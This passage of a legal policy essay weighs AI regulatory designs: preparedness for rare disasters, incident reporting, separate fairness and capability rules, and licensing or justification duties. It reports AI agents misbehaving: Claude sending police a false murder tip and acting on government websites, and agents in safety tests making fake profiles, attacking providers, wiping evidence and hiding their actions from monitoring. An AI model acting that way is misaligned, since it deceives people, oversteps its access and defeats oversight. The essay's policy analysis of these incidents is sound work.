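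In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that lawmakers should prepare for rare, society-wide disasters as well as for unfair algorithms, much as they should for pandemics. Kolt criticizes proposals such as the EU AI Act for primarily targeting immediate risks, and offers five principles of "algorithmic preparedness." The final act addresses part of this criticism in its chapter on systemic risk. The comparison with pandemics also suggests that existing procedures could help with disasters no one has predicted, since a company can practice shutting a system down without knowing what will go wrong.

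Incident reports depend less on prediction, but somebody has to notice the incident first. Claude sent the false tip on July 18, and the Philadelphia police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident wouldn't have made anyone notice sooner. Some agents may also hide what they have done. Fortune describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence.

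Even so, Anthropic's disclosures prompted a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Companies must also report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. None of this required a measure of accuracy, which supports the idea that reporting can work without one.

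### Separate rules for separate harms

A small program can be as unfair to people as a large one. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula with only two inputs, a defendant's age and number of past convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial software that ProPublica had investigated. A law that applied only to models trained with 10^25 operations would not cover such a formula, even though a judge could use it to keep someone in jail. It also wouldn't make sense to require every user of a two-input formula to test whether it could design a weapon.

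Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give another reason to keep the rules apart. Fairness depends on context, and a general-purpose model can end up screening job applicants, transcribing court hearings or summarizing medical records. Raman and colleagues therefore decline to set a fixed standard, such as the four-fifths rule, for these models. Researchers also know little about how a developer's training choices affect fairness in each later use. Raman and colleagues propose that developers fund research on this and disclose who uses their models, and that the organizations deploying the models test them in the settings where they will affect people.

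This division is sensible. A hospital can check whether transcripts are worse for patients with certain accents, which the model's developer may have no way to know. The developer is better placed to find out whether the model can break into computer networks. If whether a bias law applies depends on how someone uses a system, and whether a law on dangerous capabilities applies depends on what a model can do, one company can comply with both.

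Anyone who accepts this division has largely conceded the four-step argument, since they no longer expect accuracy rules to control dangerous capabilities. Separate rules also leave the gap described earlier, because both sets of rules can miss the salary-estimating software and the accurate police camera. To cover these systems, lawmakers would need rules triggered by something other than bias or model size.

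### Designs that would cover competence

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with products that are dangerous when they work. Kaminski points out that US rules ban medicines and nuclear reactors until regulators consider them safe enough. She also cites a law on how much pesticide may remain in food for infants and children, and such limits apply even if the pesticide works perfectly.

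The table compares four designs that lawmakers could adapt for AI.

| Design | Strength | Weakness | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Duties increase as a system becomes more powerful | Needs a reliable test of ability, which a developer may prefer its model to fail | EU duties for industrial sites that hold at least 10 tons of chlorine |
| Limit on use or scale | Works even if nobody can measure the danger precisely | Companies can split one large use into many small ones | US limits on pesticide in food |
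| Licensing | An official can refuse permission before anyone is hurt | Slow and expensive, which favors large companies | US approval of nuclear reactors |
| Duty to justify deployment | Makes the operator explain why anyone should use the system | Someone has to make a political judgment about benefits | Radiation protection rules |

Capability thresholds suit a model that can find flaws in encryption, because one success may be enough to do enormous damage. They would do less to prevent harm from cameras that identify people, unless lawmakers measured a different ability. A law could, for example, impose stricter duties on any system able to identify more than 10,000 people a day, however few it actually identified. The European rules on chlorine similarly depend on how much a site holds, not on whether it has ever leaked.

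A limit on scale would suit the camera better. Police might have to keep watchlists below a certain length, or use live facial recognition on no more than 20 days a year in any one place. A cap on use would also prevent the growth that can cancel the benefit of fewer errors, as in the model of total harm described earlier. But it would do little about an AI model that can cause harm by breaking an encryption system just once.

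Licensing lets an official refuse permission, which most state laws on frontier models don't. A license needed only for public release wouldn't have covered the unreleased models that found the weaknesses in encryption. Requiring AI developers to get permission before a large training run and again before release could cover such models. US nuclear regulation has traditionally worked in a similar way, with power companies needing one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. In the United States, a license for chatbots would also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to speak.

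The duty to justify deployment is the least familiar of these ideas in AI law, although the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed making high-risk AI unlawful until its developer justifies it. Radiation protection has required this kind of justification for decades. International guidelines contain three principles: a use of radiation must do more good than harm, operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and nobody's planned exposure may exceed a set limit, except for patients receiving medical care. The first principle applies even when the dose is low. In the first half of the twentieth century, many shoe stores had X-ray machines that showed customers how their feet fitted inside new shoes. The machines worked, but US states began to ban them in the 1950s because customers could judge the fit almost as well by walking around the store.

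Like the principle of keeping radiation doses low, accuracy rules reduce the harm from a use that someone has already decided to allow. Under a duty of justification, an employer that wanted to estimate the lowest salary each applicant would accept would first have to explain how this benefited anyone else, which would be hard however well the software worked. Police could make a much stronger case for using a camera to search a train station for a missing child, but a weaker one for using the same camera at a march.

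The strength of the duty would depend on who judged the explanations. Companies would exaggerate the benefits of their systems, as drug makers sometimes do, and a government that wanted to watch protesters would probably accept its own reasons for doing so. An independent court or regulator would be a better judge, but it would still have to compare things as different as a solved burglary and a protest someone stayed away from. Strict liability does not require approval in advance, but it applies only after an injury the law recognizes.
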